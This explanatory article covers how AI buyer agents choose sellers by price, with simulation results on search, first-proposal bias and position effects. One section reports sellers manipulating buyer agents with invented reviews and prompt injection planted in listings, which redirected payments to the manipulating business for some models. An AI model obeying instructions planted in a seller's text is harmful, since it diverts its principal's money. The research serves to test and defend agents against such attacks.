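# Marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell: how they select by price and where they fail

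## What agent marketplaces are and how an agent selects by price

An agent marketplace is a market in which software does some or all of the buying and selling. A buyer agent looks for, chooses or pays sellers on behalf of a person or organisation. A seller agent prices, describes or supplies goods and services, or negotiates their sale, on behalf of a seller. Economists use the term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for. The principal provides the money, states the need and bears the result. Simple agents were comparing the prices of compact discs in the mid-1990s. Agents that run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take a request in everyday language and complete the purchase, including payment.

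Price is easier for a buyer agent to compare than quality because price is a number. The agent can rank a thousand prices at once, but it has to infer quality from descriptions, answers to its questions or past experience. Much therefore depends on the selection rule, which the agent uses to choose one seller from a set of offers.

### A purchase from request to delivery

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where language-model agents act for both diners and restaurants. In one example, a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer, called the principal, makes the request, and the buyer agent turns it into a search query. The marketplace's search engine then returns the consideration set, which is the list of sellers the agent sees before it chooses. The agent controls the wording of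 the query, but the marketplace operator controls the search, and a restaurant can influence its place in the list only through what it has told the marketplace about itself.

The buyer agent then writes to some of the restaurants to ask, for example, whether they have live music. The seller agents answer, and any of them may send a formal proposal with items, quantities and prices. The buyer agent chooses a proposal and pays by sending a message that names it. In this simulation, only buyer agents can search, choose and pay, and only seller agents can make proposals.

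The seller handles delivery, but the restaurant simulation ends before that step. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulation of second-hand trade, includes it. After a seller agent accepts an offer, it has to arrange a meet-up or a shipment, complete the deal and rate the other party. Each agent buys and sells at the same time. It can search, look at listings and send messages, but it can buy only by making an offer with a price. A principal can also handle any of these steps instead of delegating it, for instance by approving each payment personally.

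In *Agent-mediated electronic commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes (1998) use marketing research on consumers to divide buying into six stages: noticing a need, choosing a product, choosing a merchant, negotiating terms, purchase and delivery, and service and evaluation. They compared seven early systems. Each handled at least one of the three stages from choosing a product to negotiating terms. None handled purchase and delivery, though agents have since begun to handle payment.

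### Posted prices, bargaining, auctions and tenders

An agent's work between search and payment depends on how the market sets prices. In a posted-price shop, the seller sets a price and the buyer accepts or declines it, so the buyer's agent has to compare offers. In bargaining, the two sides exchange offers until they agree or give up. Guttman and colleagues point out that bargaining merchants don't have to work out in advance what a good is worth, but that bargaining takes time and patience. The car maker Saturn's dealerships switched to fixed prices because their customers disliked haggling. Agents don't tire of haggling, which removes much of that objection.

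In an auction, bidders compete under fixed rules. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, while in a Dutch auction, the auctioneer lowers the price until someone accepts it. In a call for tenders, the buyer announces what it needs, sellers submit bids by a deadline, and the buyer awards the contract to the bid it prefers, which need not be the cheapest. Real markets mix these forms. For example, a second-hand listing usually has a posted price that both sides treat as a starting point for bargaining.

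### Reservation price, competitive price and the buyer's gain

A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay, or the lowest a seller will accept. If a diner would pay up to $20 for a meal and the restaurant would accept as little as $8, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. When they bargain, they are deciding how to divide the $12 difference. At a price of $11, the diner gains $9 and the restaurant gains $3.

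Competition narrows the range of prices. The competitive price is the one that results when each seller acts in its own interest without coordinating with rivals. If several restaurants could make the same meal at a cost of $8 and every diner saw every price, a restaurant charging $11 would lose its customers to one charging $10.50, which would lose them to one charging $10, and so on down towards $8. When the meals differ or diners see only some of the restaurants, the competitive price settles above cost, so a price above cost does not by itself show that sellers are coordinating.

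For the buyer's side Bansal and colleagues use a simple measure of utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Value is the dollar amount that meeting the need is worth to the customer. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing. If a customer who required live music buys a $10 meal at a restaurant without it, the utility is −$10, because the customer has spent $10 without meeting the need. Consumer welfare is the sum of utility over all purchases. The measure is deliberately crude. It assigns no value to the meal without music, though most people would get something out of it, and it treats every offer that fits as equally good. Comparing a plain good with a better one requires a value that varies from offer to offer.

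### Four selection rules

Suppose a buyer agent has three offers. Seller A's offer is cheap but fails a requirement, and Seller C's product is better than Seller B's.

| Seller | Price | Meets the requirements | Worth to the buyer | Worth minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | No | $0 | −$10 |
| B | $11 | Yes | $20 | $9 |
| C | $13 | Yes | $23 | $10 |

An agent that takes the lowest price picks A, and its principal loses $10. The rule is appealing because it needs only the prices, but ignoring all other information can lead to bad choices like this one.

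An agent that takes the lowest price among the offers that meet the requirements picks B. Someone has to state those requirements, and the agent has to check that offers meet them, by asking if necessary. The agent ignores anything beyond the requirements, so C makes no sale unless it drops its price below $11, even though its better product is worth $3 more to the buyer and costs $2 more. A seller in C's position has a reason to remove everything the requirements don't call for.

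An agent that picks the offer with the highest value minus price chooses C, and C could raise its price to just under $14 and still win the sale over B. This rule is best for the principal as long as the agent has the values right. Principals seldom supply those values, because few people can say how many dollars a quieter table is worth to them. In the example, a small error is enough to make C the wrong choice. If the buyer actually values C's product at $21.50, choosing C yields $8.50, while B would have yielded $9. This problem does not arise in the restaurant simulation because every offer that fits has the same value, so the lowest-priced one also has the highest value minus price.

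The remaining rule is a random choice weighted towards cheap sellers. One version gives each seller a weight of one divided by the square of its price. With A removed for failing the requirement, B's chance is

(1/11²) ÷ (1/11² + 1/13²) ≈ 0.58

and C's is about 0.42. The buyer's average gain is $9.42, between the gains from B and C. The filter matters a great deal here. If the agent leaves A in the draw, A wins 41% of the time and the average gain falls to about $1.39.

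The higher the power to which the rule raises the price, the more likely the cheaper seller is to be chosen. At a power of zero, B and C are equally likely. B's chance rises to 58% at a power of two and 84% at ten, and as the power grows further, the rule approaches the lowest-price rule. OpenRouter, which routes language-model requests, uses a power of two by default, according to its *provider routing* documentation. Customers can switch to the strict lowest price, add requirements or set a price ceiling. Spreading purchases means sometimes paying C's higher price, but a buyer who can't be sure that the cheapest seller will perform may want to keep buying from more than one.

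### The early shopping agents

Guttman and colleagues trace much of the work on negotiating agents to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which described how computers in a network could assign tasks to one another without a central controller. A machine with a task, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and states the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. The winner may split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

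Smith's main example, a network that maps vehicle traffic, does not use money. Managers pick sensor stations by location and type of sensor, and the stations prefer the nearest manager. However, the scheme already filters on requirements, and price is easy to add. In the lecture slides of Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), a bidder works out its quality and, where relevant, its price before it submits a tender.

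The first shopping agents for the public compared only prices. Andersen Consulting (later Accenture) put BargainFinder online in 1995. A shopper named a CD, and the program requested its price from nine merchants' websites. Comparing only prices affected which merchants wanted to take part. A third of them blocked the program because, according to Guttman and colleagues, they did not want to compete on price alone and it ignored the extra services on their sites. About as many little-known merchants asked to be included.

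Jango, a commercial successor from the Seattle company Netbot, avoided the blocks by sending its requests from each shopper's own browser, so that they looked like ordinary visits. It also needed less manual programming because it could learn to read a new site from sample queries, which worked in nearly half of cases. BargainFinder's programmers had to write code for every shop and repair it whenever the shop changed its pages.

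Kasbah, at the MIT Media Laboratory, added bargaining. In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report a trial on 30 October 1996 in which 171 visitors to a symposium traded mugs, watches, books and other small goods for play money. Visitors gave each agent a desired price, a reservation price and one of three strategies for moving from the first price to the second over the day. An "anxious" agent changed its price at a constant rate, while a "frugal" buyer or "greedy" seller conceded little until near the close. Agents could only ask for each other's current price or make a binding offer. Each agent approached the counterpart with the best current price. This is the lowest-price rule again, and it is sensible when the goods are identical.

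The visitors created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. Anxious buyer agents paid about 45 units for a mug and frugal ones about 25. The deal rate was high partly because the organisers added their own agents towards the end to clear the remaining stock. Visitors also kept adjusting their agents by hand. Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. Each agent had its own spending limit but no information about how much its owner had left.

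The researchers had simplified the agents because people in early tests were uneasy about letting software they could not predict make purchases for them. Tete-a-Tete, a more ambitious design from the same laboratory, negotiated warranties, delivery times and return policies as well as price, and ranked merchants by how well the whole offer suited the shopper. That comes close to choosing by value minus price, but shoppers had to state their preferences as formal constraints.

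### What language models changed

All of these programs needed someone to prepare the market for them, whether by listing nine goods or by hand-writing a reader for each shop. Language models work from free text. *FaMA* (2025) proposes an assistant for Facebook Marketplace, where private sellers write their own listings. A buyer can type that she wants a blue vintage jacket in a medium, and the agent runs the searches without her setting filters. Agents can also check requirements that no catalogue covers by asking about them. If a restaurant's page does not mention parking, the buyer agent writes to the seller agent. This makes it more practical to choose the lowest price among offers that meet the buyer's need.

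Bargaining has become less restricted in the same way, moving from yes-or-no replies in Kasbah to whole conversations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that negotiated for both consumers and merchants. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

Language-model agents are harder to inspect than Kasbah's agents, whose selection rule was a few lines of code that anyone could read. A language-model agent may be told to meet every requirement at the lowest price, but nobody can tell from the instruction alone whether it will do so. Researchers have to infer its selection rule by showing it offers and recording its choices. Most of what they know comes from simulations.

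The markets are at different stages. In retail, agents already handle real orders. Users of Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, for instance, can order food and drink inside the conversation. The restaurants and building contractors in Magentic Marketplace are synthetic. *FaMA* is a design for an existing second-hand goods platform, and *BazaarBench* is a simulated one. Agents could also buy from data tools, which sell a search result or a set of records to a program in the middle of another job.

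Model inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, is already bought and sold at large scale. Many companies host the same freely available models at different prices, and software chooses among them for each request. OpenRouter reports handling roughly 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) a month across more than 80 providers. Its default selection rule is public, including the exponent in the formula.

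## How buyer agents search for sellers and compare offers

A buyer agent can choose only among the offers it has collected, so it first has to decide how many sellers to ask. Another quote may bring a lower price, but getting it takes time and computing.

According to *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), economists usually hold that a shopper who can go back to any earlier price should stop searching once the expected saving from one more quote is no greater than the cost of getting it. The price at which the two are equal, r, is the highest offer worth accepting on the spot. It differs from the reservation price, which is the most the shopper would pay. A diner who would pay up to $20 for a meal may still turn down $12 because the next restaurant will probably charge less.

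Suppose restaurants' prices for the same meal are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $14. If the best offer so far is r, another quote beats it with probability (r − 8)/6 and then saves (r − 8)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected saving, which equals the cost of a quote, c, when

(r − 8)² ÷ 12 = c, or r = 8 + √(12c)

If a quote costs 3 cents, r is $8.60, and the agent accepts the first offer at or below that price. Only one offer in ten is that low, so the agent asks ten restaurants on average. Accepting the first offer at any price makes sense only if a quote costs $3 or more, which raises r to at least $14.

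| How the agent searches | Average number of quotes | Average price paid | Price plus quotes at 3 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | 1 | $11.00 | $11.03 |
| Takes the best of three | 3 | $9.50 | $9.59 |
| Takes the best of thirteen | 13 | $8.43 | $8.82 |
| Stops at the first offer of $8.60 or less | 10 | $8.30 | $8.60 |

An agent that has to fix the number of quotes in advance does best with thirteen. This costs 22 cents more than stopping once a quote reaches $8.60, but the agent can send all thirteen requests at once instead of waiting for each reply before writing to the next restaurant. With only three quotes, it still gets most of the possible saving.

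Sellers also differ in how much a buyer agent might save by asking them for a quote. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's general version of this problem, a choice among closed boxes that each have their own opening cost and range of rewards. Weitzman's solution gives each box a threshold at which the expected gain from opening it equals the cost. For a buyer, the threshold is a price, and the agent should first ask the seller with the lowest threshold. For example, two restaurants might both charge $11 on average, one between $8 and $14 and the other between $10 and $12. If each quote costs 3 cents, their thresholds are $8.60 and about $10.35, so the agent should first ask the restaurant with the wider price range.

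*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies the same kind of ranking to cases where checking a seller takes several steps. The buyer finishes checking one seller before moving to the next seller, and drops a seller at the first failed check. For example, an agent looking for a restaurant with live music and parking would not ask about parking after learning that a restaurant has no music.

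All of this assumes that the agent knows roughly what prices to expect. If it doesn't, it can also use its early quotes to judge whether prices are generally low or high. If it concludes that they are low, it should hold out for a lower price.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft simulation in which agents act for customers and businesses, shows how far language models are from searching this way. Agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment and receive messages. Bansal and colleagues built a small market with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a medium one with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They created versions for Mexican restaurants and for building contractors, and ran each experiment five times.

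Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or a background-checked crew. The researchers valued a purchase that met the whole request at twice the average price of the items. They instructed each buyer agent to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and told it the average total price to help it judge offers. Their measure of consumer welfare subtracts nothing for time or messages, so requesting another quote doesn't itself reduce welfare, and an ideal agent would ask every seller that might fit.

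The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules, each applied to all the businesses that sold the right items:

- choose at random;
- choose the cheapest without checking the extras;
- choose at random among businesses that also offer the extras;
- choose the cheapest business that offers everything, which is the best possible result.

In the more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries, and the marketplace returned pages of ten businesses matched on menu items, a method the researchers call lexical search. All the commercial models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did better than both rules that ignored the extras. One of those rules was to choose the lowest price, so the agents gained something by asking questions.

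In the other condition, "perfect search", the marketplace gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request. Several commercial models then came close to the best possible result. The paper highlights GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Bansal and colleagues' web summary of the same work names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Anthropic's Sonnet. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, also did well with perfect search but notably worse when they had to find the businesses themselves. The larger Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions, sometimes quitting without paying and sometimes buying far too much.

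### Why more search results led to worse purchases

When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the medium restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. A shopper who follows the search rule can't do worse with a longer list, because it can ignore the extra results. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at full effort.

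The web summary gives approximate levels of welfare, against a best possible level of about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

GPT-5's result is given as a range because the summary's text says 1,400 but its chart ends near 1,100. The lower number fits the paper's 44%. GPT-4o lost the least, but it also started lowest, and GPT-4.1 both started and finished higher.

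Most models wrote to only a handful of businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clear exception, going from about 5 messages per customer to more than 110, but its welfare still fell by about a fifth. Contacting too few sellers therefore can't fully explain the losses. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

Bansal and colleagues suspect a combination of causes. Conversations with unsuitable sellers fill up the text the model has to work from. They also make the earliest proposals more likely to be poor, and the agent may accept one of them. The market's design matters too, because the researchers generated businesses around each customer's order. With 300 businesses for 100 customers, or three per customer, most sellers in a list of 100 were probably created for someone else's order. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent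 can discard unsuitable sellers more than whether it can compare a hundred good offers.

A test outside any market suggests that comparison also gets harder as options multiply. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 candidates, in tasks such as medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text instead of more candidates did not reduce accuracy in the same way, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. With more candidates, the models became less confident in the correct answer, while their confidence in the wrong ones stayed about the same. The later the correct answer came in the list, the less likely it was to displace an early favourite. Most of the models were small and open, and none of the tasks involved shopping, but an agent reading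 a long list of sellers faces a similar task.

### First-proposal bias

In the best-known result from Magentic Marketplace, every model that managed to complete purchases strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues call this proposal bias and describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. In a talk on the work, Bansal concluded that speed matters more than quality.

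Suppose prices vary as in the example of the $8 to $14 meal. An agent that accepts 60% of first offers is acting as though getting another quote cost $1.08. An agent that accepts every first offer is acting as though another quote cost at least $3, and on average its principal pays $11 when the best of three offers would have cost $9.50.

The experiment doesn't establish that loss, however, because the paper doesn't describe the competing proposals in the test of arrival order. They may have been identical, like the three businesses in a separate test of search-result order, which differed only in their place on the list. If so, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first proposal. The claim that agents shut out better offers that arrive late is therefore an inference from this result. A direct test would make the later offers cheaper by known amounts and record how large the difference has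 to be before agents wait for them.

Other results from the same simulation are mixed on whether agents simply accept the first offer. With perfect search, the best models beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that took the first offer would probably not have done so unless cheaper sellers also replied faster. The agents may have compared prices by text message and asked only the best seller for a formal proposal, so they had already compared sellers when they accepted the first proposal. But the losses with long lists of results are consistent with agents accepting poor early offers.

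The size of the first proposal's advantage is also uncertain, although the preference itself is clear. When buying from contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, well below the stated range. In the web summary's restaurant results, the ratio is 14 for Sonnet 4.5, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 for GPT-OSS-20b. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B never chose a later proposal, so they have no ratio. The percentages behind these ratios are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen purchases per model in each market. If Sonnet 4.5 had picked the third proposal instead of the first one more time, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5.

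*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of early commitment, though by an agent that was selling. The agent faced three buyers whose opening bids were all between $9.00 and $10.50. It pursued the one who bid $10.50 and never approached the other two. The buyer it chose could pay up to $25.40, while one of the others could pay $40.11. After training, the agent quoted its list price to all three and watched their reactions before choosing one. It captured 84.7% of the available gain from trade, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent. These are single transcripts, but the bids clearly weren't equivalent, so stopping early did lose money.

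### Attempts to manipulate the buyer agent

A seller can also try to influence the search through its description, which the buyer agent reads before contacting any sellers. Bansal and colleagues compared honest descriptions with five kinds of manipulation: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity, frightening claims about competitors, and a mild and a strong form of prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting text that the model may mistake for instructions from its operator.

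The manipulations had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the strong injection diverted some of Gemini's restaurant payments. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulating business. Invented awards and reviews alone won extra sales from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

These failures are a different kind of problem from a bad rule for when to stop searching. An agent that collects ten quotes instead of one also reads ten descriptions, any of which may contain planted instructions. Searching more widely is safer only if the model can treat a seller's text as a claim to check, whether that text contains ordinary exaggeration or an outright attack.

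### Newer models in larger shops

Magentic Marketplace tested models from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun of its tests on 2026 models. The closest substitute is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which had agents shop through a browser on nine simulated websites. It has no seller agents or proposals, so it can't show whether first-proposal bias persists, but it does show when newer agents stop searching.

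Each task had one best product, which met all the buyer's requirements and beat the alternatives on every stated preference. Agents attempted every task in a neutral shop and in one that steered customers with common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, favourable ranking, countdown-style urgency and fees that appeared late. Both shops had the same products at the same true prices. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones.

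The hardest tasks had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. Even with this many products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a high level of reasoning, found the best one in 90% of runs in the neutral shop. In the steered shop it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. It treated the first page as a fair sample of the shop's products, although the shop had arranged that page to its own advantage.

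Li and colleagues also found mistakes in how agents compared products. When a request gave two preferences equal weight, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought the product that was best on whichever preference came first in the sentence. Swapping the order changed the purchase. In another test, the search page showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the buyer needed appeared only on the product's own page. An agent that correctly picked the lowest price on the search page could therefore still buy the wrong product. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model in the same family, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one with the misleadingly low search-page price.

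Newer models do better. In the steered general shop, with about 70 products per task and little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at or near zero, GPT-5.5 reached 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. Microsoft's restaurant simulation included the first three models, so its results probably understate what the best agents can do now. However, the failures on the 88-page catalogue suggest that the problem may remain.

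### Deadlines, sealed offers and shuffled lists

If speed gives sellers an unfair advantage, the simplest remedy is for the marketplace to hold all offers until a deadline and then pass them to the buyer agent together. A seller would then gain nothing by replying in one second instead of thirty. The Contract Net, the 1980 scheme for assigning tasks among computers, worked this way. The buyer has to wait, but can use the search arithmetic to decide how long is worthwhile. In the meal example, going from three offers to thirteen lowers the expected price by $1.07 and costs another 30 cents in quotes, though a hungry diner might still prefer to settle for three offers and eat sooner.

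The offers should probably be sealed, so that no seller can read a rival's offer before the deadline. Otherwise a seller could wait until the last moment and undercut the best offer by a cent, and timing would matter again, this time favoring the slowest seller. But sealing could also hurt the buyer, because sellers who can see each other's offers may keep undercutting one another. Bansal and colleagues tested neither deadlines nor sealed offers, so the case for both rests on economic reasoning.

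Even when the offers arrive together, the agent may favour the one at the top. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose between hotels and showed every choice in both orders. Five small models took the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases regardless of what it offered, while the other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. Shuffling the list protects sellers from agents that tend to take the first offer, because each seller gets an equal chance of the top place, but it doesn't help the buyer. In the meal example, an agent that takes the top offer from a shuffled list of three is choosing at random and still pays $11 on average.

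The buyer gains only if the agent makes the comparison several times in different orders and combines the answers. Lin and colleagues tested this method and another, in which models pick winners from small groups and then compare the winners. With 160 candidates, each method raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on the two tasks where they tried it, but both require extra computing. When offers list items and prices in a fixed format, ordinary code can find the cheapest one without favouring those at the top of the list, and the language model only has to check whether each offer meets the request.

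Instructing an agent to search more carefully seems to help less. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied small models that kept querying information sources after judging the results useless. Telling them the stopping rule, or the cost of each query, did not make them base the decision to stop on the evidence. Every model did better when software enforced the rule than when it was only told the rule. When one model, Qwen3-8B, was allowed to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but indiscriminately, often before it had received any real result.

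Li and colleagues reached a similar result with shopping agents. Their software makes the agent write down the buyer's requirements before it starts browsing and offers it a check before it pays. To pass, the agent has to use what it has seen to justify that it has searched enough, and look for missing facts that could change its choice. On the 88-page catalogue, the software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the steered shop from 0% to 80%. Putting the same advice into the model's instructions raised it only to 13.3%, although the agent worked almost as long. The success rate was 66.7% with only the check and 6.7% with only the written requirements, which fits the agent's main error of stopping on page one.

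The software depends on a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% with it on easier tasks, and 22.9% after training on the procedure. The software also makes shopping slower. In the general shop, runs with GPT-5.6 Terra took 2.6 times as long as without it, while the share of best purchases rose from 11.7% to 66.7%. Buyers may accept a longer wait for a quote on a laptop, but not on a plate of flautas.

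## How much weight buyer agents give to price

After collecting offers, a buyer agent has to decide how much extra to pay for a better rating or brand. Researchers estimate this amount from the agent's choices.

### Choice experiments and the logit model

In a choice experiment, researchers show an agent the same products many times while randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, labels and positions on the page. Sales records from a real shop are less useful because shops tend to put popular products at the top, so an agent that buys them may be responding to the position or to the product. Randomizing the position lets researchers measure its effect alone.

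They then fit a logit model, which gives each product a score:

score = b × ln(price) + r × rating + t × (1 if in the top row, otherwise 0) + …

The weights are b, r and t, and the researchers look for the values that best explain the agent's choices. The chance of choosing a product is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all products on the page. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) explains, this formula follows if the agent adds an independent random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and picks the highest total. The formula also assumes that the odds of choosing one product over another stay the same whatever else is on the page.

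If only price counts and b is −2, the exponential of the score is 1/price², the same weight that OpenRouter's default rule uses. The size of b therefore corresponds to the power of 2 in that rule.

The price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's chance of selection when its price rises by 1%. The logarithm of that chance is the product's score minus the logarithm of the sum. A 1% price rise changes the score by b/100 and the logarithm of the sum by b/100 times the product's share, so

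elasticity = b × (1 − share)

If b is −1.6 and the seller's share is 10%, the elasticity is −1.44, so a 1% price rise reduces the seller's sales by about 1.4%.

The weights also let researchers express any advantage as a price. Moving to the top row adds t to the score, and multiplying the price by λ changes it by b × ln λ. The two cancel when λ = exp(−t/b). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) estimated t at 1.224 and b at −1.623, so λ is about 2.13. A $20 product in the bottom row is as likely to sell as the same product at about $42.50 in the top row. The seller in the bottom row would have to cut its price by 53%, to about $9.40, to match an identical $20 product directly above it.

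### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES and copied product listings from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to put one in the basket. It could not open product pages. Its instructions said the shopper had given no particular requirements and that it should choose what would suit a typical person.

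The researchers first tested whether agents choose an offer that is simply better. They made all eight products identical except for price or rating, so only one choice was right. An agent choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Wrong when one item is 1% cheaper | Wrong when one item is 10% cheaper | Wrong when prices vary randomly by about 30 cents | Wrong when one item's rating is 0.1 higher |
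|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Newer models made fewer mistakes on price, and their remaining mistakes cost buyers little. Missing a 1% discount on a $20 product costs the buyer 20 cents. Allouah and colleagues write that random variation in prices also reduced errors, but with a 30-cent spread, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did worse than in the 1% test. This may be because the spread was the same in every category, and 30 cents is a tiny fraction of the price of a washing machine.

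In their stated reasons, some agents treated all eight products as identical. Others identified the cheapest one and then bought a different one without saying why. Some dismissed the low price as a display error or said they preferred the "standard" price.

### What agents will pay for position, labels and ratings

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The labels were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few items remained.

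All three models preferred cheaper products. Their price weights were −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a range that Allouah and colleagues call broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. The models differed much more in what they would give up for other advantages:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
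|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gains 0.1 in rating | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Doubles its number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Each figure is the price change that would return the product's chance of selection to its original level. The largest figures are extrapolations beyond most of the data, because about 95% of the random prices lay between 55% and 180% of the original and products seldom appeared at double their usual price. It is safer to conclude that position strongly affects Claude Sonnet 4's choices than that its effect equals a price change of exactly 113%.

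The best place on the page also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and those in the middle of the top row about five times as often. A shop that ranks products for one model may therefore rank them badly for another.

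A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. Advertising may still be profitable, because a sponsored product usually also gets a better position. An "Overall Pick" label raised the chance from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scarcity warning had little effect, except with Gemini, which avoided products that carried it.

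These effects do not come from misreading a screenshot. When the models received the products as a text list instead, position still mattered, and the "Overall Pick" label raised a 10% chance of being chosen to more than 55% with every model.

The wording of a product's title also affected its sales. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, acting as a seller agent, one product's features and the sales of all eight, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. The new title made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but some gains were so large that the average was still between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share. One new title put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front, and the mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points among GPT-4.1 buyers. The same title gained 5.3 points among Claude Sonnet 4 buyers, and the change among Gemini buyers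 was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Preferences among equivalent tools

Agents also choose suppliers when they need a tool in the middle of a task, such as one that forecasts the weather or translates text. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took 50 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for such services, and sorted them into ten groups of five interchangeable tools. The study used 100 requests for each group and ran every request five times, with a different tool at the top of the list each time.

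An unbiased agent is defined as one that gives each of the five tools 20% of the requests. Bias is measured by adding up how far each tool's share is from 20% and halving the total, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for an agent that always picks the same tool. Across seven models, the bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. At 0.37, one tool might get 57% of the requests while the other four got about 11% each. The bias towards particular positions ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Models tended to rely on position when no tool stood out.

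*BiasBusters* found that the best predictor of whether a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. Small changes to descriptions shifted choices. A small model trained further on text full of references to one tool also chose that tool more often. These findings don't explain all of the pattern. The bias may also grow within a conversation, since *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that agents tend to reuse the tools they chose earlier.

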